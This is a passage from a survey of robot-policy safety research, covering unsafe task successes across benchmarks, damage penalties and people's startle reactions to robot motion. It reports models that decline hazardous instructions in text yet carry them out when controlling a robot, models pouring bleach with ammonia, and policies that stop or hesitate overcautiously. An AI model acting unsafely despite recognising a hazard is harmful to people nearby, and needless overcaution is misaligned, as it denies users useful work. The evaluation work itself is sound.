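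Even a policy that recognises every object can learn to cause damage if its training rewards only reaching the goal. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a penalty to the reward in simulation:

$$r = R_{task} - w\,(d_{mech} + d_{therm} + d_{fluid})$$

The three $d$ terms measure damage from force, temperature and liquid, and $w$ sets how heavily that damage is penalised. When $w$ is zero, soaking a laptop carries no penalty. In a plate-placing task, a policy trained with the penalty completed the task without significant damage in over 80 per cent of runs, compared with almost none for a policy trained on the task reward alone.

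The penalty discourages damage but does not forbid it. Each object starts with 100 points of health. If reaching the goal earns 1 and $w$ is 0.01, a policy that inflicts 30 points of damage on the way still earns a net reward of 0.7. The formula also leaves out harms that the simulator does not model, such as toxic gas or food poisoning.

Policies that learn by imitation can pick up unsafe habits from the people who demonstrate the task. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations by operators who had no damage display, and another on a larger set from which they had removed every run that caused noticeable damage. On a real arm, the first policy spilled things onto a laptop, toppled bottles or behaved in similarly unsafe ways in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent for the second. Both completed the task at about the same rate. The difference is large, although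 each policy had only 20 trials.

A policy may also identify an object correctly without predicting what will happen to it. In Sun and colleagues' pouring task, Claude Fable 5.1 read both the bleach and the ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour in 18 of those 21. In the 174 runs where models complied with a request to put a can on a burner, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text.

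*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single model. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions when it was shown the camera images and asked about each instruction before moving, but it attempted all 15 when it controlled the robot. Of the 44 cautious sentences in its notes while acting, 42 concerned the robot's own motion, such as raising the gripper to avoid dragging a blade. Certified limits already address that sort of hazard.

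*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) points out that the vision-language-action models it studied output only actions, so they cannot refuse an instruction or ask about it. Any refusal has to come from outside the model, for instance from a filter that screens instructions. In the networks these models were built from, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly by reading the internal signals. After robot training, the classifier was much less accurate, especially when the harm was only implied.

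A model can recognise a hazard and still produce a plan that doesn't deal with it. In one set of 100 simulated runs of the watering task, Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a much older model, identified the electrical hazard every time. In 52 of those runs, its first plan included a step for putting the power strip down in a safe place but no earlier step for picking it up. The strip was still in the danger area at the end of all 52 runs, and in 32 of them the robot watered the plant anyway.

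## How often learned policies complete tasks unsafely

A robot that waters a plant beside a live power strip has followed its instruction, and most tests of learned policies would count the run as a success. Researchers call a run an unsafe success when the robot completes the instructed task but violates a safety condition. Across several benchmarks that measure this, the share of successes that are unsafe ranges from under a fifth to more than four fifths, depending largely on the tasks and on what counts as a violation.

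### Counting unsafe successes

Suppose a policy controls a robot for 100 runs, with these results:

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 15 | 25 |
| Task not completed | 30 | 30 |

The success rate is 40 per cent. The safe success rate, which counts only completed runs without a violation, is 15 per cent. Of the 40 successes, 25 (62.5 per cent) were unsafe. The violation rate, which also counts violations in failed runs, is 55 per cent.

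The violation rate can make a weak policy look safe, because a robot that never moves rarely violates anything. The safe success rate avoids this problem by counting only runs in which the robot completes the task without a violation. But it scores a robot that stops before reaching a power strip the same as one that soaks it.

### Hazards before, during and after the task

*SafeStage* applies these measures to 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe and one unsafe way to reach the goal. In 27 tasks, the hazard is present from the start. For example, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. It can do this safely by moving the bottle first. If it moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the run still passes an ordinary success check because the can reaches the plate.

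Another 40 tasks test the movement itself, for example whether an apple on its way to a bin knocks over a stack of cans. The remaining 30 test what the robot leaves behind, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. After each success, the simulation holds the robot still for five seconds and checks whether anything slides or falls.

Four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy) attempted every task 30 times with a simulated Franka arm, without any training on the benchmark. With the plain instruction, they completed the task in 33.74 per cent of the 11,640 runs but did so safely in only 9.84 per cent of all runs, so 70.84 per cent of the successes were unsafe.

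| When the hazard arises | Success rate | Safe success rate | Share of successes that were unsafe | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 91.8% |
| During the task | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 67.9% |
| After the task | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 52.1% |

Hazards present from the start caused the most trouble. The violation rate for these tasks was three times the success rate, so the robots often upset the stack and then failed to finish the task. Moving the bottle first is an extra step not in the instruction, and a policy trained to move cans onto plates has probably learned to reach straight for the can.

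GR00T had the lowest violation rate for hazards after the task, at 39.33 per cent. But it completed only 10.62 per cent of all runs, so it may rarely have got far enough to leave an object in a dangerous place. About 79 per cent of the runs it did complete were unsafe, compared with 71 per cent for Cosmos3, which completed 52.16 per cent of its runs.

Human reviewers watched 240 of the runs and confirmed about 96 per cent of the violations that the automatic scoring had flagged. The scoring had missed about 1 per cent of the violations the reviewers found. The figures are therefore a fair record of what happened in the simulation, but they do not give the rate for an ordinary kitchen, because every task was designed to contain a hazard. They may also leave out some violations, since the scoring checks each task for only one type of hazard.

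### Asking the robot to be careful

*SafeStage* tested instructions that included a general request to complete the task safely and avoid unnecessary hazards. With this request, the safe success rate rose only from 9.84 to 10.11 per cent, and 69.98 per cent of successes were still unsafe.

More specific instructions made the results worse. In the coffee-can task, the robot was told that the can was supporting the bottle and that it should move the bottle first. Across all tasks, such instructions lowered the success rate to 22.02 per cent and the safe success rate to 5.91 per cent. Violations during the task rose from 67.92 to 77.94 per cent.

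One possible reason is that the policies were trained on short commands and could not follow longer text that mentions several objects. The safe version of the coffee-can task is also harder because the robot has to grasp and put down a second object, so a policy could process the warning and still fail.

Warnings had mixed effects on general-purpose models that plan a robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues added them to four simulated tasks, for example telling the robot to move flour away before lighting a candle. With GPT-4o, the share of runs ending in a safe state rose from 66 to 73 per cent, but the safe success rate fell from 59 to 21 per cent because the robot left many more tasks unfinished. With Qwen 7B, a smaller model, the safe success rate rose from 19 to 47 per cent. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may respond differently. Developers therefore need to test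 a safety prompt on the model they plan to use, and to measure completed work as well as safe endings.

### Violations in ordinary tasks

Two other benchmarks leave existing tasks unchanged and check for violations in how the robot performs them. Both use tabletop tasks from LIBERO and kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks runs for eight kinds of violation, including contact forces above 200 N, pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm, and tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require it. Fifteen policies completed over 90 per cent of their LIBERO runs, but 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In RoboCasa365, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs were unsafe.

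More capable policies did not necessarily succeed more safely. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 81.9 per cent of its kitchen runs and GigaWorld-Policy completed 43.1 per cent, but about 46 per cent of each policy's successes were unsafe.

Many of these violations may be harmless. Nudging a mug 6 mm along a counter can count as one, although it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Likewise, a tilt just over 15 degrees can spill a nearly full cup but not one filled well below the rim. Fan and colleagues found that moderate changes to the thresholds mostly preserved the ranking of the policies, though the absolute rates depend on the thresholds.

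In a task that required moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy included a violation. This may be because the task is very hard to do without forbidden contact, or because the rule is too strict for it.

Policies can avoid some of the other violations with further training. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

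### Rules about the order of events

Some violations are visible only in the sequence of events. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that several LIBERO-based safety tests mainly check each moment separately, which limits their ability to express rules about order. *SafeManip* uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always or eventually. One of its rules is

$$\Box(\text{released} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{settled})$$

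The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever the robot releases an object, the object must eventually settle. A run that ends with the object still rolling breaks the rule.

*SafeManip* divides the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one, so that a robot doesn't look safe just because it attempted little. A robot that loses its grip on two of ten objects has more violations than one that loses its grip on the only object it grasps, but its rate is lower, at 0.2 per grasp compared with 1.0.

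The benchmark covers 90 tasks and seven policies. In LIBERO, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per event. In RoboCasa365, more successful policies tended to have more violations per event, but the comparison included only five policies and the trend was not statistically significant. The RoboCasa365 result is weak evidence that capability makes robots less safe, but it does not support the idea that safety improves automatically with capability.

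In RoboCasa365, violations rose with task length, from about 0.03 per event in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. Over 20 events, those rates would produce an average of 0.6 and 1.5 violations.

Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones, depending on the policy. Plating and serving food was an exception, with about 0.10 violations per event in successful runs and 0.06 across all runs. Robots seem to have completed these tasks partly through unsafe contact.

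### Damage to objects

Balaji and colleagues estimate physical damage in 32 simulated household tasks by deducting it from each object's 100 points of health. The deduction for contact forces in each time step is

$$d_{mech} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a weighted sum of the contact forces, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the object can withstand, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it deteriorates beyond that load. An egg has a low $\mathcal{E}$ and a high $\Lambda$. Heat damage depends on how far the temperature is outside the object's safe range, and liquid damage on how much liquid touches it. People have to set these values by hand, so the damage scores are approximations.

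The group tested GR00T on eight tasks without additional training. Averaged across the tasks, it succeeded in 60 per cent of runs but completed only 11 per cent without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of runs, but did so without damage in only 4 per cent.

When the policy moved an object from a counter into a microwave, it succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs, and none of those successes caused damage. Average health in that task was 29 out of 100, so the failed runs must have caused a lot of damage, which a count of unsafe successes would miss.

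These results are better evidence of careless handling than of danger to people, although a robot that forces doors could also crush someone's finger in one.

### Hands and people in the scene

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 75 simulated tasks for *LIBERO-Safety*, some of which require the robot to interact with a simulated person or steer around a hand holding an object. They trained eight policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from the two easier of three difficulty levels. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure, so their success rate is equivalent to the safe success rate elsewhere.

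Depending on the difficulty, the best policy, π0.5, safely completed 83 to 89 per cent of runs in the interaction tasks but only 51 to 59 per cent in the hand-avoidance tasks. An earlier policy, OpenVLA, safely completed 0 to 21 per cent of hand-avoidance runs.

At the hardest level of hand avoidance, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs and had a collision in 10.0 per cent. Most of its failed runs therefore involved no collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or reached for a similar but wrong object. A motion planner with exact information about the scene succeeded in 87 per cent of runs and never collided, so a safe route usually existed.

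A collision rate of 10 per cent would be alarming for a robot working among people, but the injury rate could be lower because some contacts might be too gentle to hurt. The simulated hands cannot reproduce people's unpredictable movements, so real collisions could be more or less common.

### Judging hazards in words and pictures

Large AI models can identify many hazards when asked about them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this ability with questions based on hospital injury reports. In the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer to about 90 per cent of the injury questions.

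*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the benchmark with text, images and video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of written scenarios, but the best models scored only 74 per cent on judging how an action would change the risk. Scores were also lower on video than on text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

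Models did worse when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to objects in a picture. For example, a model might be told that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and then be asked to point to the objects it may pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 per cent of responses included a forbidden object.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury differed from the human answers by about 0.75 s on average. A robot arm moving at 250 mm/s travels about 19 cm in that time.

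These models are more than a year old. In April 2026, Google DeepMind said that its newer Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 was 10 per cent better at detecting injury risks in video, according to Blockchain News' *Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Safety Breakthrough*. The model card for its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people. It also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

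### From recognising a hazard to acting safely

After recognising a hazard, a robot has to choose a remedy, plan the steps in the right order, carry them out and check the result. If it gets each stage right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

Leaving the power strip beside the plant was a planning failure. Zhang and colleagues found an earlier failure in a task where the robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand and could ask for help before it started. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B recognised the danger to the person in all 100 of their runs, but they never asked for help and cut the fruit unsafely every time. GPT-4o also recognised the danger every time, but it asked for help in 88 runs and safely completed 80.

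A policy can also fail at the extra steps a hazard requires without explicitly judging the hazard. Zhang and colleagues trained imitation policies on 100 demonstrations per task and compared hazardous tasks with hazard-free versions. The safe success rate was lower with the hazard present, by 50 and 59 percentage points in two watering tasks with a power strip nearby and by 20 points in a task where the robot had to move flour before lighting a candle.

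The hazardous versions have four subtasks instead of two, so some of the gap would exist even if the extra objects were harmless. If all subtasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, doubling their number would reduce a success rate of $s$ to $s^2$, a drop of at most 25 percentage points. Under these assumptions, length alone could explain the gap in the candle task but not the gaps in the watering tasks. Moving the power strip was probably harder for the policies than watering the plant.

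Many robots use a reasoning model to plan and a learned policy to move the arm, so the reasoning model can refuse to pass on an unsafe command. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether the model makes such refusals and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that testing only whether a model accepts or refuses an instruction is too narrow, and includes the choice between letting the robot recover by itself and handing control to a person.

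Refusing commands helps only if the reasoning model detects the problem in time. Cui and colleagues tested two reasoning models. One refused 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 per cent of those containing a subtle trap, while the other refused 56 and 36 per cent respectively. Even a correct command can lead to harm if the policy makes the robot knock something over while carrying it out.

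### Tests on real robots

Tests on real robots, though small, show that unsafe successes also occur outside simulation. In real-arm trials by Balaji and colleagues, the policy trained without damage information completed 14 of 20 runs, only one of them safely. The policy trained on filtered demonstrations completed 15, 13 of them safely. Both tasks were designed to have a high risk of damage.

Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs on an SO-101, a small robot arm, were unsafe. That is about 15 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 34 per cent. The test also checked for only two of their eight kinds of violation.

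*RedVLA* (2026) deliberately looked for failures in Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The arms completed more than 90 per cent of simple tasks, such as putting a pear on a bowl. When testers then placed a knife on top of the target object or put cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. This is strong evidence that a policy can be reliable in a tidy scene and unsafe after a small change, but it does not show how often such changes occur in ordinary use.

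*LEASH* (2026) reports that in physical tests, some AI models became overly cautious when people were present. A robot running such a model might have a low violation rate but be of little use in a shared kitchen.

None of these trials measures injuries or unsafe events per hour of normal use. Records from household use would be more informative, but in July 2026 The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described such robots as still far from ready for the home.

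### Motion limits during the tests

None of these benchmarks reports enforcing certified speed, zone or separation limits during its runs. Fan and colleagues came closest by basing their 200 N force threshold on ISO/TS 15066, but they used it only to score recorded runs, so nothing stopped the robot when it exceeded the threshold.

Their data give some indication of what such limits could have changed. Contacts that exceeded the force threshold typically lasted one control step in LIBERO and no more than about 200 ms in RoboCasa365, so a protective stop might come after the worst of the impact, although a lower speed beforehand would have made the impact gentler. Displaced objects and tilted cups typically stayed that way for dozens of control steps, but a motion monitor would usually not detect them.

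Developers may not expect learned policies to work without these protections. In the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends adding force control, collision-free motion planning and safety functions specific to the robot's hardware.

In the real-robot tests of *HazardArena* (2026), a human supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. Unlike a motion monitor, the supervisor could stop the robot because of what it was holding. As further precautions, the testers used an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

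## How people react to permitted but unexpected motion

A robot that moves unexpectedly can cause injuries without touching anyone. A worker may jerk a hand away from the arm and hit a shelf, or step back and trip. The motion monitor cannot detect this danger because it does not measure what people nearby expect. Benchmarks of learned policies usually miss it too, because they don't simulate people's startled reactions.

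### Predictable, legible and slow motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, and the two can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the start of the movement.

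Suppose two bins stand 20 cm apart, 60 cm in front of the gripper. If the arm is reaching for the right-hand bin, people expect it to take the straight path because that is the shortest, but early on this path could lead to either bin. Suppose an observer's belief in each bin falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 5 cm between that bin and the gripper. Halfway along the straight path, the gripper is 30.4 cm from the right-hand bin and 33.5 cm from the left-hand one, so the observer is 65 per cent sure of the right. If the arm instead swings out to 12 cm right of the centre line by the halfway point, the observer is 81 per cent sure. This detour can add as little as 1.5 cm to the path.

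*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for the legibility of a path $\xi$ that lasts a time $T$:

$$L = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the observer gives to the true goal $g^*$ after watching the motion up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments. With $f(t) = T - t$, a path scores 0.63 if the observer considers two goals equally likely until halfway through and is then certain of the true one. If the observer becomes certain after a quarter of the time, the score rises to 0.78.

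Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's path could depart from the expected one and tested the results on novices. Exaggerating the movement made it more legible within the limit, but beyond it the motion confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

Slow motion is not always predictable or legible. An arm that moves at 50 mm/s towards a point midway between the bins takes six seconds to cover half the distance, and an observer may still not know where it is going. A low speed gives people more time to respond, but slowing down can puzzle them. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) reports an experiment in which the time people spent looking at each frame of a movement was taken as a sign of how hard it was to understand. A decrease in the robot's speed affected how predictable it was. Pagliarani,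 Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, note that hesitation can mean caution, giving way, replanning or failure, and an observer may not know which.

### From surprise to injury

A startle is a fast defensive reflex in which people blink, tense the neck and jerk the shoulders or trunk. After a loud noise, the blink starts within about 0.05 s. A deliberate response to something seen usually takes 0.2 to 0.3 s, so a startled person moves before they can choose where to move.

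The hand may hit something hard or sharp on the way. A 0.6 kg hand moving at 2 m/s has 1.2 J of kinetic energy, almost ten times as much as an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 250 mm/s. This also exceeds the 0.78 J threshold for injury from a pointed corner in the scraping tests on pig skin.

Stepping back from the robot can be worse because the person may trip. If a 75 kg person falls over a pallet and their centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 590 J, however slowly the robot was moving. Separation monitoring may even let the arm speed up again as the person backs away.

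A startled person may also let go of something. Someone steadying a 5 kg part at a height of 0.9 m could drop it on their foot with about 44 J of energy. Someone carrying a pan of hot oil could burn themselves or a colleague.

People can also misjudge the arm's path without being startled. Suppose a worker thinks the arm is heading for the left-hand bin and reaches into the right-hand one. If the reach takes half a second, an arm at 250 mm/s moves 12.5 cm, which may be enough to hit the hand.

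Familiarity can also lead to injury. After hundreds of uneventful cycles, a worker may stop watching the arm, stand closer to it or reach past it to save a few seconds.

### Measuring involuntary motion

In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured how often an approaching robot startles or surprises people. They seated 29 people at a tablet opposite a Franka arm and gave them a quiz about handling the robot safely, to keep them about as busy as assembly work would. The arm first moved in squares 44 cm from the tablet, then moved straight towards the person and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another, where the fastest approaches ended closest.

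The participants knew that the robot was moving but not when it would first approach. Two people independently checked the videos for signs of startle, such as shoulder jerks and evasive head movements, and signs of surprise, such as widened eyes. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.805, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The robot arm's first approach caused significantly more reactions than later ones. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that people had not expected it at all, and left that approach out of their statistical model. The model therefore describes people who already know the arm will come towards them. A visitor or a new worker may react more often.

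They used the model to set a speed limit that should keep reactions below 15 per cent of approaches. The limit applies within 30 cm, and the published speeds fit the formula

$$v = 0.03 + 1.5\,d$$

where $v$ is in metres per second and $d$, the distance to the person's workspace, is in metres. At 15 cm the limit is about 250 mm/s, the traditional reduced speed. The arm has to move more slowly than that when it is closer, but may move faster when it is farther away. The controller, which the researchers call the Expectable Motion Unit, works alongside another that limits speed to prevent injury on contact. The robot uses whichever speed is lowest: the one the task calls for or either of the two limits.

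Eleven people then took part in a second experiment with the new speed limit.

| Distance from the tablet | Speed at that distance | Reactions, first coder | Reactions, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues consider the method successful at five of the six distances, but by the first coder's count it also missed the 15 per cent target at 5 cm. A single reaction changes a rate by about 5 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

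People reacted to a quarter to a half of approaches when the arm made its closest stop, about 4 cm from their fingertips, even though it was moving at less than an eighth of the reduced speed. They reacted far less often to an arm that moved 13 times as fast but stopped 25 cm away. For people busy with a task, stopping the arm farther away may therefore prevent more reactions than slowing it down.

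These rates measure reactions, not injuries. A raised eyebrow or a smile of relief counted as a reaction, so the arm probably made people jerk away less often than the table suggests. The experiment covered only one type of arm approaching seated people from the front, and Kirschner and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Reactions and reported comfort

Many other studies measure how people feel near a robot instead of how they move. Kirschner and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that a robot's speed correlates strongly with arousal, perceived hazard and perceived safety. Arousal is bodily alertness, which researchers often estimate from heart rate and sweating. It can rise without the person moving, so it is weaker evidence of danger than a video of someone pulling away.

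*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a similar effect on how safe pedestrians felt near a moving robot. The experiments in Dragan (2015), *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also suggest that people and robots perform joint tasks better when the motion is predictable or legible. This is a change in behaviour as well as opinion, but it does not show that fewer people flinched or tripped.

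Comfort can increase exposure to the hazard. In one study that Kirschner and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of participants were comfortable with a mobile robot less than 45 cm away. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers that distance in 0.45 s, which leaves little time to move once a person starts to react deliberately. A questionnaire on whether people felt safe may not measure how much room they had left to move.

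To estimate the risk of injury, researchers therefore need to observe people's physical reactions as well as ask them questions. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend repeated trials that assess both surprise and protective withdrawal. Research on humanoids has focused less on how people react. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with social and ethical questions, including trust and perceived safety.

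### Why a learned policy is harder to anticipate

A worker can learn the path of a programmed arm by watching a few cycles, but a learned policy may take different paths for the same task. If some training demonstrations went round a bottle on the left and others on the right, the policy may use either side. Some policies also start each calculation from random numbers, so the path can vary even when the scene doesn't. If the policy uses both sides equally often, a worker who always expects the same side is wrong half the time.

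Rare variations may surprise people more than common ones. Suppose a robot completes one cycle a minute and takes an unusual path once in 100 cycles. A worker will see that path about five times in an eight-hour shift, which is probably too seldom to be ready for it. In Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, people reacted most to the approach they didn't expect. A learned policy could keep producing unexpected movements long after the first day.

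Pauses and sudden corrections come partly from how these policies work. Many calculate a short stretch of motion, carry it out and then calculate the next from a new camera image. If a calculation takes too long, the arm may pause. If the new plan conflicts with the old one, the arm can change direction abruptly when it switches between them. At an acceleration of 5 m/s², the arm goes from 200 mm/s left to 200 mm/s right in 0.08 s. It never exceeds 250 mm/s, but a person has no time to respond deliberately.

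A filter that capped the acceleration at 1 m/s² would stretch the reversal to 0.4 s, though protective stops would have to be exempt.

An average score can hide such movements. Pagliarani and colleagues define predictability as

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s)$$

where $p_H$ is the probability that a model of human expectations gives to the whole path, for goal $g^*$ in context $s$, and $N$ is the number of steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A path with 99 steps at 0.9 and one sudden lunge at 0.001 then scores the same as a path with every step at 0.84. The first could make someone jump, while the second might just look slightly odd throughout.

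Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluations to report rare and extreme behaviour, since one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal runs. They also recommend testing learned policies when the camera's view is blocked or a person's movements are ambiguous. They argue that the robot should fall back on simple, easily recognised behaviour outside the conditions a developer has tested.

### Adaptation and smooth learned motion

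One reply is that people get used to robots, and that a policy trained on human demonstrations may move more naturally than a conventional program. The drop in reactions after the first approach supports the claim that people get used to robots. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* also cites a study in which people familiar with a robot arm's motion found it easier to predict, although the effect depended on how natural the motion was.

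Pagliarani and colleagues propose using human demonstrations as evidence of what people expect, so a policy that imitates good demonstrations could be fairly predictable. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) conditions a diffusion policy to move in a predictable or a legible style. A diffusion policy repeatedly refines random motion into a usable path. According to the paper, an earlier system for legible motion did not account for how ambiguous the scene was, and someone had to tune the strength of the effect by hand.

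Developers can train learned motion to be smooth and readable. This may not make people flinch less, because a policy that usually moves naturally can still make an occasional sudden correction.

People also adapt in different ways. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied 68 people with no experience of physically interacting with the robot, each of whom took objects from it eight times. The gripper opened when a sensor measured a pull of 3 N or, failing that, 10 seconds after the robot asked the person to take the object. Some people pulled at once, and others waited before pulling harder. Some held the object without pulling, and a few of them told the robot to let go.

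Over the repeated handovers, 48 people changed how they took the objects and 20 did not. Of the 48, 27 switched between pulling the object and only holding it, 17 switched between pulling quickly and slowly, and 4 changed only whether they used one hand or two. The 48 include people who became more hesitant as well as people who became more confident, so the study shows that people adjust to a robot but not that they settle on a safe habit.

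With a timed release, a mistaken expectation could also cause a drop. In the experiment, a large base on the gripper kept the object from falling when the fingers opened. Without the base, the object could fall if the person was only touching it while waiting for the robot to act.

Workers adapt best to a robot that keeps moving the same way. If a developer retrains the policy overnight, the arm may take a new route the next morning while the workers still expect the old one, even though the certified limits have not changed.

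### Reaching in for a dropped part

A worker who sees a part slip from the gripper may reach into the robot's zone to pick it up. COVR's *Maintain safe distance*, a test protocol from a European project on robots in shared spaces, calls this a typical case of foreseeable misuse, meaning behaviour the designer did not intend but should expect. In its example, a fence surrounds the cell except at the front, where a laser scanner detects anyone who enters.

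To test the cell, the tester attaches a measuring wire to the arm and uses an actuator in place of a person to trigger the scanner. The arm runs its real program with its real tool and workpiece while the tester triggers protective stops at different points along the path. Once the arm has stopped, its distance from the scanner's boundary must cover the person's share of the separation distance, which is the sum of the intrusion allowance, the uncertainty in the person's position and the distance they walk before the arm stops.

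In the protocol's worked example, the two allowances are 0.20 m and 0.05 m and the person moves at 1.6 m/s. The arm stops after 0.49 s at a position of 0.81 m, so the scanner has to detect the person at 1.844 m or farther. It detects them at 1.85 m, and the robot passes the test by 6 mm. In the next run, the arm takes 0.53 s to stop and the robot fails by 48 mm. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence, and COVR recommends ten repetitions.

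The actuator cannot reproduce everything a worker might do. A hand lunging at 2.0 m/s covers 1.06 m in 0.53 s, about 21 cm more than a body walking at 1.6 m/s. The intrusion allowance may cover some of the difference, but it is only 20 cm in the example. The test also ends when the arm stops, but by then the worker's hand may be directly under another part, which the hard stop may have loosened.

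Each successful stop can also encourage the habit. A worker who has retrieved 50 parts safely expects the arm to stop, and may no longer look at it before reaching in. The same worker may then reach into a neighbouring cell where the scanner's boundary is in a different place. A sloping tray that carries dropped parts out of the cell would remove the reason to reach in.

After a robot drops a part, a simple program might carry on with the next one, but a learned policy trained to recover from mistakes may try to pick up the dropped part. If a worker reaches for it too, a force-limited robot without a scanner may stop only after touching the worker's hand.

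A learned policy also makes the test harder. Under the COVR protocol, the tester has to find the point on the robot's path where it is most likely to come too close, but a learned policy has no single path. According to the protocol, robots whose paths, speeds and payloads change can be tested on a grid of combinations, though the plan can become elaborate. The protocol also requires a new validation after any change to the program, because the safety settings are often part of it. Even if retraining leaves those settings unchanged, the new policy could use postures or speeds with longer stopping distances than the ones tested.

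### A humanoid that drops to its knees

A protective action can surprise people too. In September 2026, the US company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without a fence. It detects people with AI and several types of sensor and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

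Lowering itself makes sense for a robot that has to balance. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier Digit fell over when it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller. If a 90 kg humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 1 m to 0.5 m above the floor, the energy of a possible fall drops from about 880 J to 440 J. The distance at which the robot could hit someone if it toppled also shrinks.

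A permitted movement may still startle someone. A robot that lowers its body by half a metre in one second moves at an average of 500 mm/s, twice the reduced speed for an industrial arm, although mostly downwards. A person coming round the corner with a heavy box could jump back or drop it. Someone else might think the robot had broken down and walk towards it to help.

Press coverage suggests that the purpose of the robot's kneeling is not obvious. Pearl's headline compares it to cowering and Tangermann's to flinching in fear. This is weak evidence, because both headlines are partly joking and neither article reports that the robot startled anyone. But it fits the distinction between predictable and legible motion. A trained worker may expect the robot to kneel, while a first-time visitor may not understand why it does.

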